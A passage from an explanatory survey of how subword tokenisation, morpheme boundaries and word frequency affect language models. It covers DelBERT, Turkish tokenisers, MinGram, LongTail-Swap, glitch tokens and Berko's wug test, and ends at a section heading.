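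One model used BERT's ordinary WordPiece cuts. The other, DelBERT, divided words into stems and affixes, using only entries already in BERT's vocabulary. It also undid spelling changes, so "isotopize" became "isotope ##ize", and put a hyphen after each prefix, so "superbizarre" became "super - bizarre". The hyphen lets the model use the ordinary entry for "bizarre", because BERT's vocabulary rarely has a separate entry for a stem that follows a prefix.

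Two more models showed what each part of a word contributes. One replaced all affixes with uninformative random vectors and the other did this to all stems. The table gives F1 scores on the test words, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Model | Amazon | Scientific articles | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, WordPiece cuts | .624 | .700 | .664 |
| DelBERT, derivational cuts | .639 | .723 | .701 |
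| Stems only | .573 | .697 | .684 |
| Affixes only | .539 | .603 | .596 |

DelBERT's gains of 1.5, 2.3 and 3.7 points are small but reliable, since the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.3 points for either main model. Random guessing would score about .5, and the better cuts increased BERT's margin over that score by about an eighth on two collections and by more than a fifth on Reddit.

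People who classified 100 words from each collection got between 71% (Amazon) and 78% (scientific articles) right. Hofmann and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because many of the automatic labels are hard to guess from the word alone. If F1 and accuracy are roughly comparable here, DelBERT closed about a sixth of the gap between BERT and people on Amazon, and under a third on scientific articles. But with only 100 words per collection, each human score could easily be off by four or five points.

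The model that saw only stems did about as well as BERT on scientific articles and better on Reddit. So an intact stem was at least as useful for guessing a word's topic as the whole word split in the wrong places. Sentiment depends more on how the parts combine. For example, "un-" makes "amusing" negative but "biased" positive. The stem-only model accordingly did much worse than BERT on Amazon.

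The experiment does not isolate the effect of where a word is cut. DelBERT also restores the stem's spelling and gives it a vocabulary entry that BERT has learned well as a separate word, and both changes probably helped. Because every stem came from BERT's vocabulary, the results apply to new words made of familiar parts, but not to words like "slenthem".

### Rare words and prefixes

If BERT has stored the meanings of frequent words, better cuts should help mainly with rarer words. Hofmann and colleagues therefore divided the words into those that occurred up to 5 times, 6 to 500 times and more than 500 times. DelBERT was more accurate in the two less frequent groups on all three collections. In the most frequent group, the two models were about equally accurate on scientific articles and Reddit, and BERT was slightly better on Amazon. A plausible explanation is that BERT had stored the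 meanings of frequent words for its usual pieces, and DelBERT could not retrieve them with different pieces.

The gain was also larger for words with prefixes, at 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on average, than for words with suffixes, at 1.3. WordPiece had broken up the stem in about 90% of the prefixed words but only half of the suffixed ones. After a prefix, the stem needs its own "##" entry, which it rarely has. These are some of the words for which the cut made the greatest difference, with the average probability that each model gave to the correct class:

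| Word | WordPiece cut | BERT | Derivational cut | DelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overseasoned | overseas ##oned | .22 | over - seasoned | .96 |
| superannoying | super ##ann ##oy ##ing | .28 | super - annoying | .97 |
| isotopize | iso ##top ##ize | .04 | isotope ##ize | .99 |
| inkinetic | ink ##ine ##tic | .04 | in - kinetic | .98 |

WordPiece splits "overseasoned" and "inkinetic", like "superbizarre", so that the first piece is a real word with an unrelated meaning. In "superannoying", it finds the prefix but breaks "annoying" into "##ann ##oy ##ing", and the network doesn't recover the word's meaning from those pieces.

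### Turkish with 21 tokenisers

A Turkish word can contain many suffixes, so a tokeniser has more boundaries to miss. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, trained WordPiece tokenisers with seven vocabulary sizes, from 2,000 to 128,000 entries, on 5, 20 and 80 gigabytes of text. She then trained a BERT-style model from scratch with each of the 21 tokenisers, always on the same 80 gigabytes, so the amount of training text varied only for the tokenisers.

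"Evlerimizden" (from our houses) consists of "ev" (house), "-ler" (plural), "-imiz" (our) and "-den" (from). The smallest vocabularies split it into single letters. Medium-sized ones can produce "ev ##lerimiz ##den", with both cuts at morpheme boundaries. The largest keep many frequent forms whole but cut some others badly. For example, "evleriniz" (your houses) becomes "evlerini ##z", which splits the ending "-iniz".

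The table shows results for the tokenisers trained on 80 gigabytes. The last row measures how well the cuts match morpheme boundaries in a separate list of Turkish words, averaged over all three amounts of text:

| Score (%) | 5,000 entries | 10,000 | 32,000 | 52,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | 83.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy | 78 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
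| Recognising paraphrases, F1 | 58 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Part of speech, accuracy | 91 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 92 |
| Dependency parsing, accuracy | 65 | 66 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Match with morpheme boundaries, F1 | 63 | 64 | 68 | 61 | not included |

Altinok concludes that tokenisers score higher when their boundaries match morpheme boundaries better, particularly on sentiment and on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, but the figures don't support this. Every task in the table has its best score with a vocabulary of 52,000 entries, where the match with morpheme boundaries is the worst of the four measured. Grammaticality scores were close to chance for most tokenisers, and two of the three groups did best with the largest vocabularies.

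Training the tokeniser on more text made little consistent difference. With 52,000 entries, sentiment accuracy was 85.4%, 85.0% and 85.7% for 5, 20 and 80 gigabytes. Scores on the remaining tasks fluctuated too much to show a trend, so a difference of one or two points means little. F1 for recognising names ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, with the best result from 128,000 entries and 20 gigabytes. For rating the similarity of two sentences, the correlation with human ratings was 0.66 with 2,000 entries and 20 gigabytes but 0.17 with 52,000. Even parsing was unstable. With tokenisers trained on 5 gigabytes, accuracy dropped from 63% at 10,000 entries to 43% at 32,000, then rose to 68% at 52,000.

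The boundary measurements are also doubtful. According to them, four of the tokenisers with 20,000 or 128,000 entries cut almost every test word into single letters, yet Altinok reports only one to two and a half pieces per word for the same tokenisers on ordinary text. She left both sizes out of the averages.

### Morphemes as units

Altinok tested actual morphemes only in a separate experiment, with older networks and no pretrained language model. Two analysis programs divided the words into stems and suffixes, and an LSTM read the pieces in both directions. For comparison, she trained models on whole words and on single characters:

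| Task | Characters | Words | Morphemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names, F1 | 0.70 | about 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Similarity of two sentences, correlation | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Recognising paraphrases, accuracy | 0.62 | about 0.60 | 0.62 |

Morphemes were clearly better than whole words on the first two tasks. Their advantage over characters is harder to interpret, because the character model used a convolutional network for the two sentence tasks. On grammatical tasks, whole words reached only about 60% accuracy for parts of speech and 19% for parsing, against 92% and 57% for characters.

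This experiment doesn't show whether morphemes are better than WordPiece, since no network used both. Altinok cites two earlier Turkish studies that made this comparison with transformers. Toraman and colleagues (2023) found morphemes slightly worse than BPE and WordPiece. Erkaya and Güngör (2023) got small but consistent gains from a tokeniser that keeps suffixes whole.

Altinok expects morpheme units to help with unseen stems, because a model can still recognise the suffixes attached to them. But she gives no separate score for words with unseen stems. The closest evidence is how often WordPiece keeps stems whole. With a vocabulary of 5,000 to 52,000 entries, it kept more than 95% of common dictionary forms in one piece, but only 24% to 58% of a longer list that included rare ones.

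*Morpheus* (2026) describes a Turkish tokeniser that handles rare stems much better. It uses a neural network to predict morpheme boundaries and cuts 70% of rare roots exactly. Its overall boundary score is 0.61, compared with 0.44 for byte-level BPE. But cutting rare roots correctly was not enough to improve predictions overall. A language model using the tokeniser needed 2.8% more bits per character than one using BPE. Its sequences were also 30% longer, and it generated text 1.8 times more slowly. The developers have not yet compared the two tokenisers on equal amounts of text or in larger models, where the small loss in prediction might disappear.

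### Does a better match help in general?

Some of the best support for morpheme boundaries comes from a simple change to how tokenisers treat spaces. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the "beat" at the start of "beatable" is a different vocabulary entry from the "beat" inside "unbeatable", just as BERT has separate entries for "less" and "##less". Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, made every space a separate token, so that a string has the same entry wherever it occurs.

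Gow-Smith and colleagues trained tokenisers with 16,000 entries on a million sentences of English Wikipedia and compared the cuts with four lists of correctly divided words. With the new treatment of spaces, the average boundary F1 rose from 43.0 to 50.9 for BPE and from 59.7 to 62.4 for Kudo's unigram tokeniser. "Unicycle", which the ordinary unigram tokeniser had cut into "un", "i" and "cycle", became "uni" and "cycle". They then trained transformers from scratch with each tokeniser and fine-tuned them. The new treatment improved results on tasks with many complex words and made no difference to general language understanding.

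Studies across many tokenisers or languages have found little link between matching morphemes and task performance. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) compares tokenisers for Telugu, Hindi and English. The correlation between boundary F1 and average task performance was 0.33, which was not statistically significant. The choice between BPE and the unigram method mattered much more. After the analysis controlled for this choice, a better match with morphemes helped only in tasks about sentence structure.

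*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) compares how well token boundaries match morpheme boundaries with the published task scores of existing models. After adjusting for model size and each language's share of the training data, it reports that this match explained very little of the differences in performance, and that the correlation was slightly negative.

These results are compatible with those of Hofmann and colleagues. Their test consisted entirely of complex words without context, and the gain came from words that were not very frequent. In ordinary text such words are a small minority, and a model can often infer their sentiment or topic from the rest of the sentence. An average over whole texts or tasks can therefore hide a real benefit. DelBERT also had an advantage over a model trained from scratch, because BERT had already learned good vectors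 for "bizarre" and "kinetic" as separate words.

A cut also provides much less information than a full grammatical analysis. The human analysis that lowered perplexity in Vania and Lopez's experiments included labels such as case and number, which a tokeniser doesn't supply. A model also doesn't always need cuts at morpheme boundaries, since GPT-4 could inflect invented Arabic roots even though its tokeniser mostly doesn't cut words there.

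### What comparisons between languages can't show

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that much of the evidence on morphology and language models is unreliable because several factors vary at once. They list six that researchers need to control: the choice of languages, how they group those languages, the tokenisation method, the vocabulary size relative to the training data, the source of the texts, and the measure of performance.

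Their main example is a 2025 study by Arnett and Bergen, who asked why perplexity tends to be higher in agglutinative languages such as Turkish than in fusional ones such as English. Arnett and Bergen ruled out poorly placed cuts, partly because tokenisers seemed to match morphemes better in agglutinative languages. But their measure, MorphScore, only checks whether a tokeniser cuts between the stem and the first suffix. Poelman and colleagues compare it with a score that counts all boundaries and penalises unnecessary cuts. "Arabaları" (a form of the Turkish word for "car") consists of "araba", "-lar" and "-ı":

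| Cut | MorphScore | F1 for all boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| gather, ed | 1 | 1.0 |
| g, a, t, h, e, r, e, d | 1 | 0.25 |
| araba, lar, ı | 1 | 1.0 |
| araba, ları | 1 | 0.5 |
| arabalar, ı | 0 | 0.5 |

A tokeniser that cut every word into letters would get a perfect MorphScore. The measure also leaves out boundaries between suffixes, which tokenisers miss more often. In Hungarian words with at least three morphemes, a unigram tokeniser found 71% of the boundaries after the stem but only 44% of the others. When Poelman and colleagues counted all boundaries, neither group of languages was consistently better. Turkish scored 47 and Hungarian 56, compared with 40 for English, but Finnish scored only 25.

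Data size and script are hard to separate too, because a megabyte of text holds less content in some languages than in others. Arnett and Bergen found that the gap between the language groups shrank when they adjusted each model's training data for this, and concluded that data size had caused the gap. However, the adjusted models also had larger vocabularies, different tokenisers and a different set of languages. Only three languages appeared in all three of the study's main experiments. The remaining gap was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.077), but that doesn't show it is zero.

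Perplexity is hard to compare between languages, even on translations of the same text. In an example with invented figures, Poelman and colleagues give a Spanish model a perplexity of 20 on "Sabe jugar al ajedrez", and an English model 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are correct translations, so which model looks better depends on the translation chosen.

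This criticism weakens the case against cutting words at morpheme boundaries, but it isn't evidence for cutting them there. It applies only partly to the 70-language study, which also counts unnecessary cuts and uses task scores instead of perplexity. But that study took its task scores from Arnett and Bergen, and it too compares models of different languages, so it can't show what would happen if one language's tokeniser cut words differently.

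Poelman and colleagues suggest a different reason why some languages are harder to model. For each piece, they counted how many different pieces followed it within a word. The average was 2.1 in English, 4.0 in German and 7.1 in Finnish, so a Finnish model has more possible continuations to choose from. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis for future experiments. If it is right, the difficulty comes from how many ways the pieces can combine, and cutting words in different places would solve only part of the problem.

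### MinGram: fewer pieces or better ones?

A cleaner test changes only the tokeniser and keeps the language, training text and model the same. Land (2026), in *MinGram*, did this for nine tokenisers in English. The MinGram tokeniser balances short sequences against plausible pieces. It starts from a BPE vocabulary about 15% larger than needed and cuts each word into as few pieces as possible. If several cuts use equally few pieces, it chooses the one whose pieces are most probable. It re-estimates the probabilities from these cuts, then removes the least probable pieces.

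BPE cuts "spaceship" into "sp", "aces" and "hip", while MinGram and the standard unigram tokeniser produce "space" and "ship". MinGram is not always better, since it cuts "southeast" into "s", "outh" and "east", where the unigram tokeniser produces "south" and "east".

With each tokeniser, Land trained 20 language models of 24 layers from scratch on 5.86 billion tokens. The scores are in bits per byte, which, like bits per character, allow comparisons between tokenisers (lower is better). The morphology score measures how closely the pieces correspond to grammatical features, and higher is better:

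| Tokeniser | Morphology score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0.98 | 0.7127 |
| MinGram | 0.57 | 0.7123 |
| BPE | 0.43 | 0.7138 |
| ConvexTok | 0.36 | 0.7132 |
| PathPiece | 0.34 | 0.7131 |

ConvexTok and PathPiece aim only to use as few pieces as possible. The six tokenisers with the highest morphology scores had better bits per byte than the other three, which gives some support to the idea that plausible pieces help, but the relationship disappears within each group. The unigram tokeniser matched morphology best by far but had slightly worse bits per byte than MinGram. BPE had the worst bits per byte, although its pieces matched morphology better than those of ConvexTok and PathPiece.

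Something other than morphology must therefore play a part. One candidate is wasted vocabulary, since 172 of BPE's pieces were extremely rare in the training text, compared with 9 of MinGram's. But the best tokeniser beat BPE by only 0.22%, and the models' scores on general tasks varied too much between runs to separate most of the tokenisers.

### Marking where words begin and end

A change that doesn't aim at morpheme boundaries brought a larger improvement. Land and Meister (2026) returned to duplicate entries for words with and without a preceding space. The two forms may share no pieces. In one of OpenAI's tokenisers, "together" is a single entry after a space but becomes "to" and "gether" without one, and 5,178 words have a similar mismatch. In the ordinary tokenisers they trained for six languages, 18% to 39% of the vocabulary consisted of entries that differed from another only by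 a space.

They put a mark, written · here, on both sides of every word and removed the space between two marked words. "The cat" becomes "·The·" and "·cat·", and a program restores the space wherever two marks meet. Unlike Schuster and Nakajima's marks for voice search, these are always present, so "cat" has the same form after a space, a quotation mark or a bracket. An extended version also marks punctuation and numbers and replaces most capital letters with a code, so that "The" and "the" can share an entry.

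Land and Meister trained models with 298 million parameters from scratch, three for each tokeniser and language. These are the bits per byte with BPE:

| Tokeniser | English | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spaces | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Marks around words | 0.8768 | 0.5432 | 0.8546 |
| Extended version | 0.8793 | 0.5422 | 0.8546 |

The marks improved predictions by about 1% in English and up to 1.5% in Russian. In the same English experiment, replacing BPE with MinGram improved predictions by only 0.2%. In Korean the marks made no significant difference, and Land and Meister don't know why.

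Whether the marked tokenisers match morphemes better depends on how one counts words that stay whole. On English words, adding marks raised BPE's MorphScore from 0.19 to about 0.66 if whole words count as correct, but lowered it from 0.11 to 0.05 if they don't count. The two results differ because about 65% of the test words were single entries with marks, and only 8% without. But this comparison is misleading, because the test presents words without the space that normally precedes them. With the space added, the ordinary tokeniser scored 0.70 when whole words counted as correct, slightly more than the marked ones.

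The gain is therefore unlikely to come from better cuts inside words. It may come from learning one vector for a word from all its occurrences, or from showing the model explicitly where words begin and end. Land and Meister's experiments don't separate the two effects. The marks can even reduce the sharing of pieces between words, since a piece at the beginning of a word now has a different entry from the same piece in the middle or at the end. A stem after a prefix, such as "bizarre" in "superbizarre", still doesn't share an entry with the separate word.

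## LongTail-Swap: how well models know words they have rarely met

Splitting a word in the right places helps only if its pieces mean something. "Kumquat", "salsify" (a root vegetable) and most surnames, like "slenthem", have no parts that hint at what they refer to. A model can learn about them only from the sentences in which they occur, and rare words occur in few sentences.

### Asking BERT what a kumquat is

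Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Rare Words*, had BERT complete short sentences. For "A lime is a …", its most probable answers were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit". For "A kumquat is a …", they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". BERT also failed on "unicycle", which its tokeniser splits into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle". Splitting it into "uni" and "cycle" might have helped. But BERT also completed "A salsify is a …" with "cocktail" and "toilet", and no way of splitting "salsify" would reveal that it is a plant.

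Schick and Schütze turned this idea into a test by taking related words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, so a correct answer in tenth place earns 0.1. They grouped the words by how often they occur in a Wikipedia text of almost a billion words. These are the results for the smaller version of BERT:

| What BERT had to supply | Under 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
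|---|---|---|---|
| A category ("fruit" for "lingonberry") | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| A related word ("pizza" for "samosa") | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
| The opposite | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| The correct spelling of a misspelt word | 0.020 | – | – |

BERT's own training text was several times larger, so it had seen these words more often than the counts suggest. The scores for opposites are less reliable than the others because the two rarer groups together contain only about 100 words.

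### BERTRAM: a vector from spelling and sentences

MIMICK computes a missing word vector from spelling alone, which can't work for "salsify". *Attentive Mimicking* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) also uses the sentences in which the word occurs. It averages learned vectors for the word's letter strings, averages the vectors of the surrounding words, and combines the two results. It gives more weight to sentences that resemble each other, because they are more likely to be informative.

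These vectors raised BERT's overall score on words with fewer than 10 occurrences from 0.112 to 0.251. However, almost half of the test words in this group are misspellings, which account for about four-fifths of the gain, judging by the separate scores. The score for naming a category rose only from 0.276 to 0.300.

Schick and Schütze (2019), in *BERTRAM*, used BERT itself to read the sentences, so that word order counts and the spelling can influence how the network interprets the context. For "washables" in "other washables such as trousers", the input is the vector computed from the spelling, a colon, and the sentence with "washables" hidden. The colon imitates a dictionary entry. If h_i is BERT's final vector at the hidden position in sentence i, the word's new vector is

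v = Σ_i ρ_i (A h_i + b)

A and b are learned, and the weights ρ_i add up to 1. As in MIMICK, the training targets are the known vectors of frequent words. For frequent words that BERT's tokeniser splits into pieces, Schick and Schütze first searched for a single vector that affects the neighbouring words the same way the pieces do.

BERTRAM scored 0.269 on the rarest words, slightly more than the earlier method. On words with 10 to 99 occurrences, it raised the score from 0.234 to 0.367, while the earlier method reached 0.267. That group contains no misspellings, so the gain there is better evidence that BERTRAM learns meaning from the sentences.

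Ordinary test sets contain too few rare words to show such differences. Schick and Schütze therefore replaced important words in three of them with rare synonyms or misspellings, turning "vineyards" into "vineries", for example. They kept only texts that BERT classified correctly at first but got wrong when those words were hidden. Here BERT received its usual pieces, then a slash and the BERTRAM vector:

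| Task | BERT | With MIMICK | With BERTRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 50.5% | 37.2% | 56.4% |
| News topic | 56.5% | 45.3% | 62.9% |
| Type of thing described | 49.3% | 36.5% | 65.7% |

When BERTRAM could also use the unlabelled test texts as example sentences, accuracy on the last task rose to 74.2%. The test texts added at most three sentences per word for more than 90% of the rare words.

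### Building a test from the training text

In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) started from the training text, so they knew how often each word appeared in it, information that the earlier BERT tests did not include. They used the two text collections of the BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. The collections contain 10 million and 100 million words from sources such as Wikipedia, children's stories, film subtitles and speech to children.

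They built the test in four steps:

1. Count every noun and verb and sort them into groups by frequency: once, 2 to 3 times, 4 to 7 times and so on, up to 512 times or more. Drop a rare word if its other forms make it much more familiar.
2. Have a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, write a sentence for each word.
3. Pair the sentences and swap their target words, which makes both sentences wrong.
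4. Have Llama check each pair, and discard those it can't solve.

The tested model should give the correct sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, and guessing scores 50%. Each target word appears in one correct and one incorrect sentence, so a general preference for one of the two words doesn't help. There are three tasks:

| Task | Correct | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | The cat is sleeping on the mat | The boat is sleeping on the mat |
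| InflectionSwap | He couldn't sleep last night | He couldn't sleeping last night |
| AgreementSwap | The strategist analyzes | The strategists analyzes |

WordSwap tests meaning, so both words belong to the same word class and frequency group. For this task, the check in step 4 also shows whether the training text contains enough information to work out how the word is used. Llama receives a training sentence in which the made-up word "blick" replaces the target word, and must pick which of two new sentences uses "blick" correctly. InflectionSwap swaps two forms of one word, including forms that never occurred in training if another form did. AgreementSwap covers verbs, reflexive pronouns ("himself", "themselves") and determiners ("this", "these"), sometimes with a phrase such as "that can be trusted" between the words that must agree.

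### Meaning suffers most

Algayres and colleagues tested eight model designs from the BabyLM challenge, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The designs include models similar to BERT, models similar to GPT and mixtures of the two, with roughly 125 to 150 million parameters. All use subwords. GPT-BERT, one of the mixtures, had the highest average score with both amounts of training data, at 88% and 89%, while the weakest models scored about 70%.

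The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost, on average, between the most frequent and the rarest group:

| Task | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| InflectionSwap | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| AgreementSwap | 12.6 | 7.9 |

WordSwap accuracy fell with every step down in frequency. On AgreementSwap, the accuracy of models trained on 100 million words had no reliable link with frequency. This makes sense, since a model can often use the final "-s" to match "strategists" with "analyze" without knowing what a strategist is.

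Rare words also separated the models more clearly than common words did. Among models trained on 100 million words, the gap in WordSwap accuracy between the best and the worst was 3.8 times as large for words seen once as for the most frequent words.

Accuracy nevertheless stayed above chance for words that occurred only once. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the pieces may carry some of the meaning, or that a single training example may be enough to learn something, but they did not test which is right. The rest of the training text matters too. Models trained on 100 million words did better on the rarest words than models trained on 10 million, although those words occurred equally often in both training sets.

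When a model saw a training sentence containing the rare word just before the test sentence, WordSwap accuracy rose by about five points for words seen fewer than eight times. Most of the models could therefore use information they had failed to retain from training. The added sentence usually made results worse for more frequent words and for the two grammatical tasks.

### Whole words, pieces and characters

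Algayres and colleagues predicted that models would handle the grammar of rare words better if their units separate endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the stem. They expected characters to be worse for meaning, because longer sequences make it harder to learn which words occur together. To test this, they trained the same 12-layer transformer on different units. BLiMP, included for comparison, is an established grammar test that consists mostly of common words:

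| Units | LongTail-Swap, 10 million | LongTail-Swap, 100 million | BLiMP, 10 million | BLiMP, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 72.0% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 73.8% |
| BPE, 50,000 pieces | 73.6% | 83.5% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| BPE, 16,000 pieces | 76.7% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 74.1% |
| Characters | 81.8% | 85.7% | 64.6% | 72.1% |

The prediction was largely right. On InflectionSwap and AgreementSwap, smaller units gave better results, and the character models were almost as accurate on rare words as on frequent ones. On WordSwap, larger vocabularies generally did better. The character models therefore lead the table because two of the three tasks test grammar, and their lead is not evidence that they know more about what rare words mean. This agrees with Vania and Lopez's conclusion that such models learn affixes better than roots.

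In one clear exception on WordSwap, the whole-word model dropped to chance on words that occurred once in 100 million words of training text, although it did better on words that occurred once when it was trained on 10 million. Algayres and colleagues suspect that a model of fixed size forgets a single occurrence when it learns from so much other text. A whole-word model also cannot use pieces of a rare word that appear in other words.

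Character-level models' lead over models with 16,000 BPE pieces shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.4 when both are trained on ten times as much text. The 1.4-point lead may not be real, because the 50,000-piece models differed by nearly as much, 1.2 and 1.3 points, from versions that the BabyLM organisers trained with the same design.

### Entries that a model never learned

A string can also have its own vocabulary entry and still be unfamiliar to the model. Developers often train the tokeniser on less text than the model, or on different text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that a string may be common enough in the tokeniser's text to get an entry, but too rare in the model's text to get a useful vector. Such entries are called glitch tokens because they can make a model behave strangely. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome",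 which is a single token. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When the string was written with a space, as "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these entries from the model's weights. When a model has separate tables for input and output vectors, as many do, an input vector gets useful updates only when its token occurs in the training text. Otherwise it stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training method keeps reducing all weights slightly. A very short input vector therefore suggests that the model has rarely or never seen its token.

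If the model uses one table for both purposes, they look at the direction of the vectors instead. At every position, training lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all get similar updates, so their vectors drift in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of entries known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u, and compute the distance of each token's vector e_i from it:

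C_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

A value near 0 means the token points in nearly the same direction as the unused entries. They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a model repeat any ordinary token. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% for every prompt. When they tested every eligible token of OLMo, a model with public training data, more than nine in ten of the tokens that failed were among the most suspicious 2%.

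| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The share was typically between 0.1% and 1%. The first four rows support the explanation that tokens end up under-trained when the tokeniser and the model are trained on different text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. They include "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known glitch token, which was not among those confirmed in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were trained on the same collection, and only ten tokens were under-trained. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokeniser but was trained on different text,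 and it has 178 under-trained tokens.

BPE itself adds unused entries because it keeps the intermediate result of every merge. In the earlier example with "newer" and "wider", "er" never appears again once "er·" exists. GPT-2's entry "TheNitrome" is likewise left over from the username "TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for program code, to a single document that demonstrated how long a variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model to variable names and their parts.

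Tang and colleagues report much higher rates for ten models, from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in an older Mistral model. But they count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and a model may fail at spelling or counting even with well-trained tokens. So these higher rates are not evidence that the problem has grown.

Their repair method shows that a model can handle a string worse as a single token than as its parts. For each faulty token, they looked for other tokens that spell the same string and gave those to the unchanged model. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens. Across five models, average accuracy on questions and copying tasks involving such strings rose from 45% to 68%.

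### Rare words in larger models

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters could define 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". At the highest precision tested, they defined between 62% and 96% of the words correctly. Three Qwen2.5 models with the same tokeniser scored 68% with 0.5 billion parameters, 87% with 1.5 billion and 90% with 7 billion. The true figures are probably higher, because the automatic scoring rejected many correct definitions that used unexpected words.

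Singh and colleagues mainly studied compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a home computer. Under the strongest compression, a Granite model with 1 billion parameters defined 48% of the words correctly, down from 84%, but it still included the requested word in its sentences almost as often as before. For example, it no longer identified "dirge" (a song of mourning) as an English word, but it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". In all eight models below 2 billion parameters, compression damaged definitions of rare words more than those of common ones, while most models above 3 billion lost little. The loss depended strongly on model size but hardly at all on the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

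Larger models thus know more rare words, but they still handle them less well than common ones. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 parts of BLiMP with words of controlled frequency. Their rarest words occur about once in 6 to 60 million words of text. These are the shares of sentence pairs in which a model preferred the grammatical sentence:

| Model | Frequent words | Rarest words |
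|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 76.0% |

The losses are small on average, but in the Qwen and Gemma families the larger model lost more than the smaller one. The losses also varied widely between kinds of grammatical knowledge. Models still handled agreement well with rare words, but they did much worse when they had to know something about a particular word. For instance, "flounce" takes no object, so "Splicers weren't readjusted" is possible but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not. When White and Arase asked six models directly whether such passive sentences were acceptable, accuracy was 15 points lower with the rarest words.

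Three native speakers judged a sample of the sentences. On the constructions where the models got worse, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% with frequent words to 87.7% with the rarest, and they were undecided about twice as often. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence, the models' drop shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so unclear test sentences explain only part of the gap. A roughly tenfold increase in size within these model families did not close the gap, though neither study included the leading proprietary models.

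## Invented words: can large language models inflect and derive them?

When a model handles a rare real word correctly, the right form may have been in its training data. A word that occurs once in 60 million words of text occurs more than 16,000 times in a trillion, and large models train on trillions of tokens. Invented words rule out this explanation if they don't appear in the training data.

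### Berko's wugs

Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, used invented words to find out whether children know rules or only the forms they have heard. Children could not have memorised an invented plural such as "gutches", as they might have memorised "witches". Berko showed each child a picture of a birdlike animal, called it a "wug", then showed two and let the child finish the sentence "There are two …". Berko also asked for past tenses, possessives and derived words, such as a name for a man whose job is to "zib".

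These are the shares of correct answers for some of the words:

| Answer | Preschool children (4 to 5 years) | First-graders (5½ to 7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| wugs (invented) | 76% | 97% |
| glasses (real) | 75% | 99% |
| tasses (invented) | 28% | 39% |
| melted (real) | 72% | 74% |
| motted (invented) | 32% | 33% |

Nearly all the first-graders knew "glasses", but only 39% could form "tasses", which needs the same ending. If tested only on real words, most of them would have seemed to know a rule they could not yet apply. Berko judged the answers against those of twelve adults, and where the adults disagreed, as with "heafs" and "heaves", she accepted both.

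"Wug" is no longer a good test word for language models, because the experiment is famous and "wugs" appears all over the web. Researchers need new words, and the safest way to check that a word is new to a model is to search the model's training text for it.

### "-ity" or "-ness"?

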